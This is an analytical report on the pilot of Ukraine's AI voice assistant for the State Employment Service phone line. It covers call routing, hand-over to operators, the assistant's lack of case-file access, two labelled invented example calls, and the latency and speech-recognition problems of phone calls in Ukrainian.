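# Ukraine's AI voice assistant for the State Employment Service phone line

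## What Ukraine launched and the phone line it serves

The AI voice assistant of Ukraine's State Employment Service answers phone calls from the public and talks with callers in Ukrainian. The State Employment Service is the state body that registers unemployed people, pays unemployment benefit, finds vacancies and funds training. The Ministry of Economy and Environment announced the assistant on 21 July 2026, having developed it with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices and voice agents. At the time, the ministry was piloting it on the service's phone line with real callers.

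The assistant mainly covers the phone line when human operators can't. It takes all calls outside business hours and keeps the line open during air raid alerts, when the operators go to shelters, according to the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine's *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine's First AI Voice Assistant* (2026). During business hours, it answers some of the general questions alongside the operators. It transfers callers to an operator when they need one, according to ElevenLabs' *Transforming Ukraine's employment services with AI voice agents*. After the pilot, the ministry plans to evaluate the results and consider using the same approach in other government services.

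The ministry's announcement quotes three people, all from the bodies that built or run the assistant. Oleksandr Tsybort, the deputy minister in charge of digital development, gave the main results, including nearly 2,700 calls handled. (The ministry's English page misspells his name as "Tsybor".) Yuliia Zhovtiak, director of the State Employment Service, spoke about round-the-clock access. Oswin Kruger Ruiz, who leads public-sector work in ElevenLabs' engineering team, spoke about security and keeping a service running in wartime. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Dengi.ua's *Ринок праці* (2026), for example, repeats the ministry's statement and attributes it to the press office.

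### The employment service and its callers

More than 200,000 people were officially registered as unemployed in June 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine launches beta testing of Obriy labor market platform*. The register includes only people who have applied to the service, unlike the unemployment rate. Eurasia Foundation's *To Address Persistent Unemployment, Ukraine Turns to a Digital Solution* (2026) puts that rate at nearly 16% at the end of 2025 and reports that women make up 81% of the unemployed, up from 55% before the war.

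Employers also use the service, and UNN's *Labor market at the beginning of 2026* (2026) reports that just over 41,000 of them brought it more than 111,000 vacancies in the first two months of 2026. By the end of June, open vacancies outnumbered registered unemployed people by more than two to one, according to Черненко (2026), in *Две вакансии на одного безработного*. But many of the jobs do not fit the people looking for work. The Eurasia Foundation lists shortages of doctors, electricians, plumbers, welders and mechanics, and notes that conscription has made traditionally male jobs harder to fill. Much of the employment service's work is therefore retraining and matching, and both lead to questions.

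The ministry's announcement has no breakdown of what people ring about. The nearest thing to one comes from a separate, regional line that the employment centre for Donetsk region runs under its own number. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *Call Center* (2026) lists the subjects on which its staff advise:

- how to register with the employment service
- current vacancies
- vocational training and retraining
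- state employment support programmes
- help for employers, including compensation and recruitment

Calls on these subjects vary widely. Some callers ask questions that have the same correct answer for everybody in their position, so nobody needs to open a file to answer them. For example, a person who fled the fighting may ask whether they can register as unemployed without an employment record book, the paper booklet that holds a worker's job history. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *How internally displaced persons can register with the employment center* (2026) explains that they can if they have official displaced status and have left an area where hostilities are going on.

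Other calls require staff to do more than give out information. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *One Phone Call Can Change Your Professional Life* (2026) describes how Dmytro, a former emergency worker from Kramatorsk, called about a vacancy in Uzhhorod, at the other end of the country. That job was no longer available, but the person who took the call found another that suited his experience, and he started on 6 May. The regional administration chose to publish this success story, so it doesn't show how often such calls end well.

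Even the general answers soon go out of date. In October 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers changed the rules for training through the employment service and put new limits on training vouchers, as РБК-Україна's *Навчання від Служби зайнятості в Україні змінюється* reports. Whether a person or the AI assistant answers the phone, the answers have to follow the new rules from the day they take effect.

Many people never need to call. They can apply for unemployed status at any hour through Diia, the national portal for public services, according to Donetsk Regional State Administration's *Looking for a job?* (2026). The phone line presumably gets more than its share of people who are uncomfortable online or who got stuck on the website.

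Before the assistant was introduced, operators took an average of 30 to 40 seconds to answer, according to ElevenLabs. That is not long for a public hotline, and unanswered calls were probably the bigger problem. Nobody answered during air raid alerts, when operators went to shelters, or outside working hours, when ElevenLabs says more than 20% of calls came in. The company also mentions rigid menus and long waits, but it is describing government hotlines in general and does not specify whether this line had a menu.

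The line is small. Tsybort spoke of scaling the assistant up from around 4,000 calls a month, and that figure has to mean the calls to the whole line: the assistant itself took about 2,700 in 80 days, or roughly 1,000 a month. Four thousand a month is about 130 calls a day for the entire country, or one call a month for every fifty people on the unemployment register. If a fifth of those calls came outside working hours, around 800 people a month used to ring and reach nobody. (The ministry expects far more calls in future, up to 80,000 a month.)

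Neither the ministry's announcement nor ElevenLabs' account gives the number of operators or their working hours, which matter to anyone who wants to copy the project. Without the hours, readers can't tell whether "outside business hours" means evenings only or weekends as well. They also can't judge how heavy a load 130 calls a day is without knowing whether three operators or twenty share it.

### How the assistant differs from a menu, a scripted bot and a chatbot

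Organisations have automated their phone lines for decades, but Ukraine's voice assistant differs from earlier systems. A caller to the State Employment Service might, for example, have lost their employment record book and want to register.

A recorded menu asks the caller to press a key to choose an option. Our caller presses 2 for registration and hears a recording about registration in general. If the recording does not mention record books, the caller has to wait for an operator or give up. The menu can process only key presses, but it plays only what someone at the service has written and approved.

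A scripted voice bot lets the caller speak instead of pressing keys. Software turns the speech into text, looks for words or phrases that its designers expected, and follows the matching branch of the script. The word "register" might lead to the same general message as before, while "without my record book" has no effect unless a designer anticipated it. Such a bot works well for narrow tasks, such as taking down a meter reading, but poorly when callers explain their situation in their own words, as people who ring an employment service tend to do.

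Text chatbots run on a website or in an app. Older ones follow scripts, much like the voice bot. Newer ones use a language model, an AI model that can compose a reply to a freely worded question. A newer one could probably deal with the record book. But the caller would need to have an internet connection, find the right page and type, and some people phone because they can't or would rather not do those things.

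The caller dials the usual number and talks. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, the language model works out a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine says the assistant differs from text chatbots because it answers the phone by itself. ElevenLabs contrasts it with scripted bots, saying it works from what the caller means and not just from keywords.

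For a public service, the main new risk of this flexibility is that a language model can produce a sentence nobody approved, and it may sound just as confident when it is wrong. A recording can be out of date or irrelevant, but it only plays approved wording. This is why so much of the work on such an assistant goes into limiting what it may answer and checking what it did answer.

### From partnership to pilot

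The project began with a different ministry, the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which announced a partnership with ElevenLabs to add voice to government services on 26 September 2025, at the IT Arena conference in Lviv. Tech.eu's *Ukrainian government taps ElevenLabs to power its 'agentive state' vision* quotes the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, on a future in which people deal with the state through a single request or a voice message. The first product was a "digital twin" of Fedorov, a chatbot that could take voice messages and reply in the same form. ElevenLabs' *Ukrainian Public Services Will Speak Through AI* lists the next products as voice features for Diia, educational apps and the ministry's internal tools, but the list doesn't include a phone line or anything about employment.

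*Voice AI in Diia* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) reported on 6 November that Fedorov and Mati Staniszewski, the co-founder and chief executive of ElevenLabs, had met at the WINWIN Summit and agreed to cooperate further. The two sides also signed a memorandum of understanding in Kyiv. ElevenLabs later said they signed it "earlier this year", which suggests 2026, but gave no month.

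The Ministry of Economy became involved through the memorandum. ElevenLabs' *Using AI to make public services work for all Ukrainian citizens* describes meetings with the ministries of health, education, economy and foreign affairs, and mentions that the Ministry of Economy was integrating AI agents into Obrii, its new labour market platform. Some of ElevenLabs' "forward deployed engineers", whom the company places with customers to get its product working there, stayed in Kyiv to work with Ukrainian teams. By February 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation had early voice services, which its chief AI officer, Danylo Tsvok, presented at ElevenLabs' summit in London, according to the ministry's *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice* (2026).

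Neither the Ministry of Economy's announcement nor ElevenLabs' account gives the date of the assistant's first call, but the pilot began no later than about 2 May 2026. ElevenLabs reports 2,698 calls in the first 80 days, and the ministry cited nearly 2,700 on 21 July, so the 80 days must have ended by then. If the partners stopped counting some time before the announcement, the pilot began earlier. The assistant had therefore been taking calls for at least eleven weeks before the official launch.

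The partners also describe the assistant's status differently. The ministry said it was "already operating in pilot mode", while ElevenLabs lists it among deployments "now in production", a software term for systems doing real work for real users. The two descriptions are compatible, and ElevenLabs also uses the word "pilot" further down the same page. But "in production" sounds settled, and the ministry still had to evaluate the results and decide what came next, so "pilot" is the safer description to use when judging the evidence.

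### Obrii, the platform behind the assistant

The assistant is one of several services that the ministry is developing around Obrii. The name, sometimes spelled Obriy in English, is Ukrainian for "horizon". According to the ministry's definition, reprinted by Dengi.ua, Obrii brings together information about vacancies, skills, education and public services so that people can find work or training faster and the state can base its decisions on current data. Until now, this information has been in separate registries. The ministry also wants the state to offer help with jobs and training before people ask.

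NV reports that Obrii is aimed at 12.5 million economically inactive Ukrainians, including veterans, displaced people, people with disabilities, young people, mothers and people over 50. Economy minister Oleksii Sobolev expected it to help bring at least 100,000 people into the labour market by the end of 2026.

The ministry is developing the platform with the State Employment Service, the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the Better Regulation Delivery Office, a Ukrainian policy organisation. The United Kingdom and six other governments support the work through a fund, and Google added a grant of $5 million (Sereda, *Google is providing $5 million to support the development of 'Obriy'*). The software company Kitsoft (2026) provided the technical foundation. ElevenLabs supplies only the voice assistant, so Obrii's progress is a poor guide to the assistant's quality, and vice versa.

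Tsybort showed Obrii to an audience in December 2025. The ministry first presented it to future users and partners in Kyiv on 8 June 2026, according to AmCham Ukraine's *Obrii. Opportunities Ahead. Presentation of Ukraine's Digital Labor Market Ecosystem* (2026). At that point, the ministry planned to test two services until the end of June and open both in the Diia app in July: a grant for professional training and a way to resign remotely from an employer in occupied territory.

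The plan was delayed, and the ministry was only starting to test the resignation service in late July, according to Delo.ua's *Працівники на окупованих територіях зможуть дистанційно звільнитися через "Дію"*. This may be partly because the government resolution behind the service came into force only on 7 July, according to *On simplifying the termination of employment relationships*. The resignation service opened in the Diia app in October as Obrii's first service, while the training grants had not yet launched.

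The resignation service is for the thousands of people who fled the war but remained, on paper, employees of firms in places that Russia now occupies. While still formally employed, they could not take another official job or register as unemployed. The news agency UNN described the new procedure on 9 October, in a report that Новости Украины Сегодня reposted as *В "Дії" стала доступна услуга дистанционного увольнения с работы на ВОТ*. The worker signs an application in the app. The system checks whether the employer's area is on the official list of occupied territories and combat zones, then records the resignation, notifies the employer and updates the state registers. The job ends the next day. From the start of the full-scale invasion until the service launched, 11,714 people had taken such applications to the employment service.

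A service like this can spare some people a call about paperwork, but it can also lead to new calls, because it frees people to register as unemployed and they then have new questions. The parts of Obrii that matter most to the line's callers are not yet available. In January the Eurasia Foundation listed registration as unemployed and applications for financial assistance among the platform's first-stage services, but by June NV was listing registration and the assignment of unemployment benefit among the additions planned for the near future.

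## Choosing which calls the assistant takes and when an operator takes over

Who deals with a call to the State Employment Service depends on whether any operators are at work and whether the answer is in the caller's own file. Working hours and air raid alerts settle the first point, which gives the line three regimes:

| When the call comes in | Who answers | If the question needs the caller's file |
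|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Operators, with the assistant taking some of the calls | The assistant transfers the caller to an operator |
| Air raid alert | The assistant, until the operators return | Nobody can look until the operators are back |
| Outside working hours | The assistant | Nobody can look until the next shift |

The Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine says the assistant answers around 20% of routine enquiries during working hours. These are general questions that can be answered without a file. Neither the ministry nor ElevenLabs has explained how the line chooses which daytime callers get the assistant. It could send every fifth call there, send only the calls that come in when all the operators are busy, or let callers choose from a menu. If the assistant gets only the overflow, its callers arrive when operators are least available, so handing them over to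 an operator is harder.

ElevenLabs says the assistant "recognizes these moments" and takes all the calls during an alert, but doesn't explain how. The assistant could follow the official alert feed or check the contact centre's record of which operators are at their desks. The second method seems safer because Ukraine issues alerts region by region, so operators may be in a shelter while the caller's town is quiet, or the other way round. Operators also need time to return to their desks after an alert ends. Anyone copying the design also has to decide what happens to people who are already talking to an operator when the siren goes off. The Ukrainian partners haven't described that case.

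The ministry claims "almost 100% coverage" outside working hours and during alerts. *AI почав приймати дзвінки на гарячій лінії служби зайнятості* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, describes the same result as almost 100% of calls *received*. That description is better because the figure can only cover whether calls were picked up, and some callers will have had questions that the assistant could not answer.

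### Sorting the questions

After sorting calls by the rule about files, a service still has to choose which general questions to start with. *Virtuální asistentka Eva* (Kantorová and Koudele, 2026) describes how the Czech Labour Office, which runs a phone assistant named Eva, sorted possible call scenarios by difficulty and expected benefit. On a Ukrainian list sorted that way, "Which documents do I need to register?" would be near the top, since many people presumably ask it and the answer is the same for all of them. "Which course should I take?" would be much lower, although answering it doesn't require a file either.

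The consultancy Gartner (2026) also advises starting with a narrow set of issues that the system reliably resolves and adding others later. In its survey, only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The survey covered chatbots in general, and people who call an employment service at night have fewer alternatives than shoppers do. Still, a caller who gets a useless answer in the first week may well hang up on the assistant even after it has improved.

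### How a hand-over works

A hand-over begins when the assistant's language model judges that the caller needs an operator. ElevenLabs' *Transfer to number* explains that developers on its platform write the conditions for a transfer in ordinary language, such as "User explicitly requests to speak to a human", and the model compares the conversation with them. The model may not apply these conditions consistently. For example, "I've been waiting since the fifth" is harder to interpret than "Where is my benefit payment?" because it mentions neither money nor a file. A team should therefore test the conditions on phrases that real callers use. Apart from the general rule about case files, nobody has published the conditions for the Ukrainian line.

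Next, the assistant checks that an operator is available. *Transfer to number* doesn't include this step, so the Ukrainian project presumably connected the assistant to the contact centre's software. It's unclear whether an operator who is on another call counts as unavailable. This matters because it makes sense for a caller to wait two minutes for a busy operator, but not for one who is in a shelter. The check also has to reserve the operator, or another call may reach them first.

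ElevenLabs says the assistant did not transfer a single caller to an unavailable line during the whole pilot. That is a good result for the callers it transferred, since none of them were left holding for an operator who wasn't there. But the claim leaves out callers who needed an operator when the check found nobody free, because the assistant does not transfer those calls. A line with no operators at all would have the same record. A better test would be how many callers needed an operator and how many of them got one, but ElevenLabs has published neither number.

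If an operator is free, the assistant tells the caller about the transfer and connects the call. The platform can either ring the operator and join everyone in a conference call, or have the phone system redirect the call.

The operator also gets an AI-generated summary of the conversation so far, which ElevenLabs says reduces the time operators spend asking the same questions. How the summary arrives depends on the phone connection. With Twilio and Exotel, two phone providers the platform supports, the assistant can read the summary aloud to the operator before the caller joins. It can't do this over a SIP trunk, an internet connection to an organisation's own phone system. The platform can attach up to 256 bytes of data to some SIP trunk transfers, enough for at most 128 Cyrillic letters, and drops anything longer. ElevenLabs recommends sending a short identifier instead, which the operator's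 software could use to find the full text. The Ukrainian partners haven't said which method they use. Anyone planning a similar line would benefit from finding out early what their phone connection can carry.

A summary also has to be right, and the operator has to take it in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at hand-overs in customer service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce. All of them pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but the paper found nothing to show whether the person receiving it had understood it. On a phone line, the assistant may also have misheard the caller. One short question from the operator ("You're ringing about your October payment?") takes five seconds and would catch most of these mistakes, although the usual advice is that callers should never have to repeat themselves.

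### Why the assistant can't open case files

ElevenLabs says the assistant has no access to case files and will not read out sensitive information such as payment statuses or application details. The second limit is useful even without access to the files, because a language model asked about a payment could easily make up an answer such as "It should arrive on Friday." The rule would matter more if the ministry ever gave the assistant access, and the ministry plans for Obrii to connect AI services to government registers.

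The main thing the bar prevents is giving personal information to the wrong person. Anybody can ring a public number, and a former husband or a debt collector may know enough about someone to pass a few security questions. However cleverly such a caller talks to the assistant, there is no file for it to reveal. The service also doesn't need to solve the problem of identifying people by phone before it can launch. (Data protection law adds its own reasons to be careful.)

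The drawback is that callers can't get answers about their own cases at night or during an alert. General questions can often wait until morning, or the caller can look up the answer online, but a missing payment is more urgent and can't be looked up in a public guide. Without a breakdown of calls by subject, it's impossible to tell how many night callers have this kind of question.

Ukraine made a different choice for Diia.AI, the AI assistant of the Diia portal. People can use their voice to access personal records such as insurance contributions and to request income certificates, according to GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*. But people log in to Diia, so the system knows whose records to open. Callers to the phone line could likewise confirm their identity in the Diia app, and the assistant could then give them one fact, such as the date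 of their last payment. This would help only people who have the app, and neither partner has announced such a plan. For a pilot, the complete bar seems right, provided that callers with personal questions can reach an operator later.

### Two invented calls

The two callers below are invented, but the rules about training vouchers are real.

Olha, a 48-year-old bookkeeper, calls at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in November 2026 and asks the assistant how to get a voucher to train as a social worker.

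In 2026, a voucher pays up to 33,280 hryvnias for training. The Donetsk region's guide, *Education That Opens New Opportunities* (January 2026), lists the basic conditions: applicants must already have a vocational or higher education, be insured and not be registered as unemployed. Vouchers are also limited to certain groups, and Olha qualifies because she is over 45. (Displaced people received 947 of the 1,227 vouchers issued in the region last year.) The guide's next step is for applicants to take their documents to an employment centre.

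In November that answer is no longer enough, because a government resolution of 7 October also requires every applicant to have a letter from an employer, Dengi.ua reports. The employer must either promise to hire the applicant for a specific vacancy straight after the training or confirm that a current employee needs retraining. Applicants also have to choose a school from the state education register. Olha wants to leave bookkeeping, so her present firm is unlikely to help. The assistant's most useful advice is to find an employer who will promise her a job as a social worker. If it gave her the January answer, she would collect her diploma and other papers but still couldn't get a voucher.

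Olha then mentions that she took a course two years ago. The October rules exclude people who have trained at the expense of the state unemployment insurance fund in the past three years. They exempt people who can no longer do their old job for health reasons and have a medical certificate to prove it, and people displaced since 24 February 2022 who have not retrained at the fund's expense since then. If Olha knows that her firm paid for the course, the assistant can tell her that this rule doesn't affect her. If she doesn't know who paid, the enquiry is no longer routine because someone has to check her file, and the assistant should hand her over to an operator with a summary such as "Employed, 48, wants a voucher, took a course in 2024, doesn't know who paid".

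The new rules are also a good test of the knowledge base, the approved texts an assistant is supposed to answer from. Some registered unemployed people keep their benefit while they train. Dengi.ua and РБК-Україна include everyone aged 45 or over, but Finance.ua's *Ваучер на нову професію* (2026) includes people of that age only if they have more than 15 years of insurance contributions. All three cite the employment service. An assistant that left out the contribution requirement could wrongly tell a 50-year-old with ten years of contributions that the payments would continue. The knowledge base should therefore follow the resolution itself, not a summary of it.

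Andrii calls at 9 p.m. because his unemployment benefit is two days late. The assistant answers, but it can't open his file, which contains the reason for the delay. The operators have almost certainly gone home, so it can't transfer him to one.

The assistant can give Andrii only limited help. It can tell him straight away that it has no access to payments, so that he doesn't spend five minutes rephrasing the question. It can also tell him when the operators open and what to have ready when he rings. It can't tell him whether the money is on its way, whether a document is missing or whether the service has stopped his benefit, and it shouldn't guess. He's slightly better off than if the phone had gone unanswered, but he still has to ring again in the morning, even though his first call will count as answered.

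If he had wanted to register as unemployed, the assistant could have sent him to the Diia portal, where he could apply that evening. If he had called during an alert at 11 a.m., he would have had the same conversation, but he might have reached an operator within an hour or two.

### Assistant first or operator first

During working hours, but not at night, a line can either put every caller through to the assistant first or let callers go straight to an operator. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the first arrangement as standard in customer support. A chatbot takes each request and passes on whatever it can't resolve. The system then has to decide how far to rely on the chatbot and how to divide the staff's limited time.

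A rough calculation shows when having the assistant answer first saves callers time. Suppose callers wait *W* seconds for an operator and then talk for *T* seconds. Going straight to an operator takes *W* + *T* seconds. If callers first spend an average of *A* seconds with the assistant, and it resolves a share *p* of the calls, the average becomes *A* + (1 − *p*)(*W* + *T*). The assistant therefore saves time only if *A* is less than *p*(*W* + *T*).

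Before the pilot, *W* was about 35 seconds. ElevenLabs reports that the assistant handles about 20% of routine questions end to end. If *p* is therefore 0.2 and a talk with an operator lasts three minutes, the assistant has 43 seconds per caller before it takes people more time than it saves. That is barely enough for a greeting, a question and an answer. If the summary saves the operator half a minute on each transferred call, the limit rises to 67 seconds. If the assistant could resolve 60% of calls, the limit would be more than two minutes even without that saving.

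On these assumptions, daytime callers gain little from talking to the assistant first. The operators gain more, because a fifth of the calls never reach them. This reduction isn't worth much on a line with about 130 calls a day, but it would be on a far busier one.

Callers also seem to dislike having to go through a bot first, apart from any time it takes. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) ran online experiments with money at stake, in which people could choose to use a chatbot. Participants chose it less often than they would have if they only wanted to save time. The researchers attribute much of this to "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with an imperfect first stage that may only lead to a transfer. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, adds that distrust of algorithms can strengthen this aversion. The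 remedies they examined include transferring people to a human faster after the bot fails and telling them in advance which questions suit it. A phone assistant could do the second in one opening sentence: "I can answer general questions, but I can't see your file."

Ukraine seems to have chosen a mix. The assistant took only about a quarter of all calls, mostly outside working hours. Most daytime callers therefore probably reached an operator without talking to the assistant first.

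### How soon to offer a person

Some phone systems connect callers to a person as soon as they ask. Others make callers ask two or three times, in case the system can still solve the problem. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service chats, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). When the AI handed over a chat because the problem was beyond its abilities, customers gave about the same ratings as those who had dealt with a human throughout and were no more likely to come back with the problem, though the chats took longer. When the system handed over a chat because it had detected frustration, the human was much less able to turn the chat around. Staff who stepped in before the system called them did better and partly restored the customer's mood.

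These were written chats with an online retailer, and the customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems from the start. Even so, the results are a good reason not to make callers fail several times before they can reach an operator. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) similarly advises that the system should offer the transfer before the user has to insist, and explain why. It also argues that a high hand-over rate is not in itself a sign of failure, which matters when a contract rewards the supplier for the share of calls that never reach an operator.

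For a line like Ukraine's, an early hand-over is easy to justify when the question concerns the caller's file, because the assistant can't access it and a second attempt won't help. Repeating the question makes sense only when the assistant didn't catch what the caller said, and once is probably enough. A caller who asks for a person should get one without having to give a reason. Letting callers press a key for an operator would also be sensible, because a keypress works even when the assistant can't understand them.

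ElevenLabs' platform allows transfers on request, but neither the company nor the ministry has said whether callers to the employment service can use this option, or how many failed attempts the assistant allows. ElevenLabs says only that the assistant hands over calls "when it makes sense to do so".

### When nobody is free

The simplest solution for callers like Andrii is to tell them when to ring again. This adds no work for the service, but the caller has to phone twice. The assistant could also take a message for the operators or book a callback. The ministry and ElevenLabs mention neither option, so it isn't known what the assistant offers someone who needs an operator at 9 p.m.

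Callbacks would suit this line well. It gets about 27 calls a day outside working hours. If a third of those callers needed an operator, the staff would have nine people to ring each morning, and more on a Monday if the line is closed at weekends. Before dialling, the operator could read the summary that the assistant already writes for hand-overs and open the file. Callbacks would also spread out the work after an alert, when everyone who failed to reach an operator may otherwise ring again at the same time.

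To offer callbacks, the service has to store each caller's phone number and reason for calling, and decide how often to try again if nobody picks up. Fraudsters could also ring people and pretend to be the employment service returning their call, so the assistant could give each caller a short code, which the operator would repeat when ringing back.

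## Turning a phone call in Ukrainian into a spoken answer

Olha, the invented bookkeeper who wants to retrain as a social worker, might ask the assistant, «Я не перебуваю на обліку. Чи можу я отримати ваучер?» ("I'm not registered. Can I get a voucher?"). She means registered as unemployed, a status that would rule out a voucher.

The assistant runs on ElevenAgents, ElevenLabs' platform for voice agents. According to ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents*, the platform includes speech recognition, a language model, speech synthesis and a turn-taking model that controls when the agent talks and when it listens.

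The partners have published much less about the Ukrainian line. ElevenLabs mentions compressed phone audio and a wide mix of accents. Neither the company nor the ministry has named the language model, speech recogniser or voice they chose, or described the knowledge base. The platform's documentation therefore shows what the assistant could do, but not how the ministry set it up.

### From the caller's words to a reply

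Olha's phone turns her voice into digital audio, and the phone network carries it to the platform. Speech recognition transcribes her words as she talks, and the turn-taking model estimates when she has finished. The platform then has to give the language model the rules on vouchers.

ElevenLabs' *Knowledge base* describes two ways the platform can give the approved texts to the model. If the texts are short, the platform includes them in full in the model's instructions, so every rule is available on every turn. Otherwise, it searches the texts and passes on only the most relevant passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The platform switches to searching automatically when the knowledge base is too large to fit, according to ElevenLabs' *Retrieval augmented generation RAG*. A few pages on registration and vouchers would probably fit, but the full regulations on unemployment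 benefit, training and employer compensation might not.

The software rewrites the caller's question before searching, because people speak in fragments. If Olha next asks "And at 48?", those words alone won't find anything about vouchers, so a model has to turn them into something like "voucher eligibility at age 48". The software then converts this query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the passages closest in meaning, as ElevenLabs describes. The passages it finds can still be out of date.

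The language model receives these passages, its standing instructions and the conversation so far. ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* says customers can use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some open models that ElevenLabs hosts, or their own model. A good reply to Olha would be something like "You may be able to. Vouchers are only for certain groups, and you need a letter from an employer. How old are you?"

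Speech synthesis can start on the first words of the reply while the model is still writing the rest. Ukrainian makes this step harder because ordinary text doesn't mark stress, which can change a word's meaning (*за́мок* is a castle, *замо́к* is a lock). Number words also change their endings with grammatical case, so the voucher limit, written "до 33 280 гривень", must be read as "до тридцяти трьох тисяч двохсот вісімдесяти гривень". A wrong ending only sounds clumsy, but if the voice skips "двохсот", the caller hears a sum 200 hryvnias too low. ElevenLabs says that clear, natural Ukrainian is hard to produce and that callers trust the voice, but it gives no results from a listening test.

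### How long the caller waits for a reply

The best public breakdown of the delay is *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), from the phone provider Twilio. Its figures are targets for a newly launched agent of ordinary design, measured from when the caller stops speaking to when they hear the reply. They exclude the knowledge base search, which ElevenLabs says takes around 250 milliseconds. The table adds this search time to Twilio's figures.

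| Step | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Audio travels from the phone to the provider's network | 40 |
| Buffering and decoding | 55 |
| Speech recognition, including detecting the end of the question | 350 |
| Knowledge base search | 250 |
| Language model, up to the first words of the reply | 375 |
| Speech synthesis, up to the first sound | 100 |
| Buffering the outgoing audio | 30 |
| Everything else, such as re-encoding and the trip back | 165 |
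| Total | 1,365 |

The 165 milliseconds are what remains of Twilio's 1,115-millisecond total after subtracting the steps it gives figures for. With the search included, Olha waits about 1.4 seconds before each reply, close to the 1,400-millisecond upper limit that Twilio recommends for an agent at launch. Over five replies, that adds up to about seven seconds of silence. This delay is separate from the time to answer, which is the wait before a person or machine picks up.

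ElevenLabs advertises faster parts, including live speech recognition that takes about 150 milliseconds. Its *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* puts its fastest speech synthesis at about 75 milliseconds. These figures leave out network delays, and the 150 can't simply replace Twilio's 350, because Twilio's figure includes the time needed to be reasonably sure that the caller has finished. ElevenLabs' *How we engineered RAG to be 50% faster* reports that the company also cut the median time for rewriting the caller's question from 326 milliseconds to 155.

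The language model may take up a larger share of the response time in Ukrainian. Models process text in pieces called tokens. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (Trokhymovych, Oliinyk and Nyzhnyk, 2026) says that standard software splits Ukrainian words into too many tokens, which slows the model down. According to another paper in the proceedings of the *Workshop on Ukrainian Natural Language Processing* (2026), a Ukrainian word takes two to three times as many tokens as its English equivalent. A benchmark run in English will therefore probably overstate a model's speed on this line.

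When the language model is slow, the platform can fill the silence with a phrase such as "Let me think…", a feature that ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* calls a soft timeout. The caller waits just as long but knows that the line hasn't gone dead, which is useful on a phone, where no screen shows that anything is happening.

### Pauses and interruptions

Olha's question has two sentences, and she may well pause between them. The simplest way to detect the end of a question is to wait for a fixed period of silence, which Twilio says most systems set at around 500 milliseconds. If Olha pauses for 700 milliseconds, the assistant takes "I'm not registered" as the whole question and starts explaining how to register. She then continues with her second sentence while the assistant is still talking.

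Newer systems also use intonation and wording. The wording helps when somebody stops after "I'd like to ask about", because the sentence is unfinished. It doesn't help with Olha, whose first sentence is complete, so only her intonation might indicate that she has more to say.

Such systems can also keep waiting after the caller has finished. Twilio warns that this happens with accents, poor lines and people who speak at an irregular pace. The average delay falls, but some callers wait much longer, so a team should look at the slowest replies as well as the average.

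A system can reduce the damage from both mistakes by starting a reply early and discarding it if the caller keeps talking. ElevenLabs' platform predicts when the caller will finish and may send the same conversation to the language model more than once in a turn. Twilio says that to cancel a reply cleanly, the system has to stop the model, delete any audio waiting to be played and correct its record of the conversation.

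To be accurate, the record of the conversation should include only the part of each reply that the caller heard. Suppose the assistant is listing the conditions for a voucher and a caller interrupts before it reaches the employer's letter. If the record contains the full reply, the language model will continue as though she knows about the letter, and she may end the call without having heard of it.

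According to LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling*, many voice agents stop talking whenever they detect speech, and a cough or an "mm-hmm" can interrupt them unintentionally. With such an agent, Ukrainian callers who say "угу" to show they are following would keep cutting off the answer. But an agent that ignored every sound would be worse, since callers couldn't stop it when it misunderstood them.

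The platform lets customers adjust how quickly the agent takes its turn to speak. An October 2025 version of ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* recommended the "eager" setting for customer service and the "patient" one for collecting details such as phone numbers. The eager setting seems a poor choice for an employment service, whose callers often need two or three sentences to explain their situation. Neither partner has said which setting the Ukrainian line uses.

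### Models that work directly with speech

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without first turning the question into text. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, according to *μ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with several users. These models can listen and talk at the same time, so they handle overlapping speech more naturally. ElevenLabs also offers such models, which customers can use in ElevenAgents instead of the chain. The company hasn't said which of the two the employment service uses.

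The direct approach needs fewer steps, which often makes it faster. It also keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone and emphasis, according to LiveKit's *Build your first AI voice agent Python*. In Ukrainian this can affect the meaning, because a yes-or-no question may have the same words as a statement and differ only in intonation. If a recogniser puts a full stop after "Ваучер можна отримати без листа", it turns the question "Can I get a voucher without a letter?" into a statement.

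On the other hand, LiveKit's *Understand and improve agent latency* describes speech-to-speech models as less flexible and less reliable at calling tools, the functions an agent uses to do things such as transfer a call. The chain also leaves a transcript, a set of retrieved passages and a written reply, so a reviewer can see which step went wrong. If a better Ukrainian recogniser comes out, the service can switch to it without replacing the other parts. For a public body that has to explain its mistakes, these advantages probably matter more than a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay.

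### Why phone audio is harder

A traditional phone line samples the voice 8,000 times a second, so it carries only frequencies up to 4,000 hertz. Speech recognisers typically use audio sampled 16,000 times a second, according to Twilio. Software can convert phone audio to the higher rate, but it can't restore the missing sound. Much of what distinguishes consonants such as *с* and *ф* lies above 4,000 hertz, so they are easier to confuse on the phone than in a studio recording. People can usually guess the word from context, and recognisers do something similar, but context is little help with a surname or a number.

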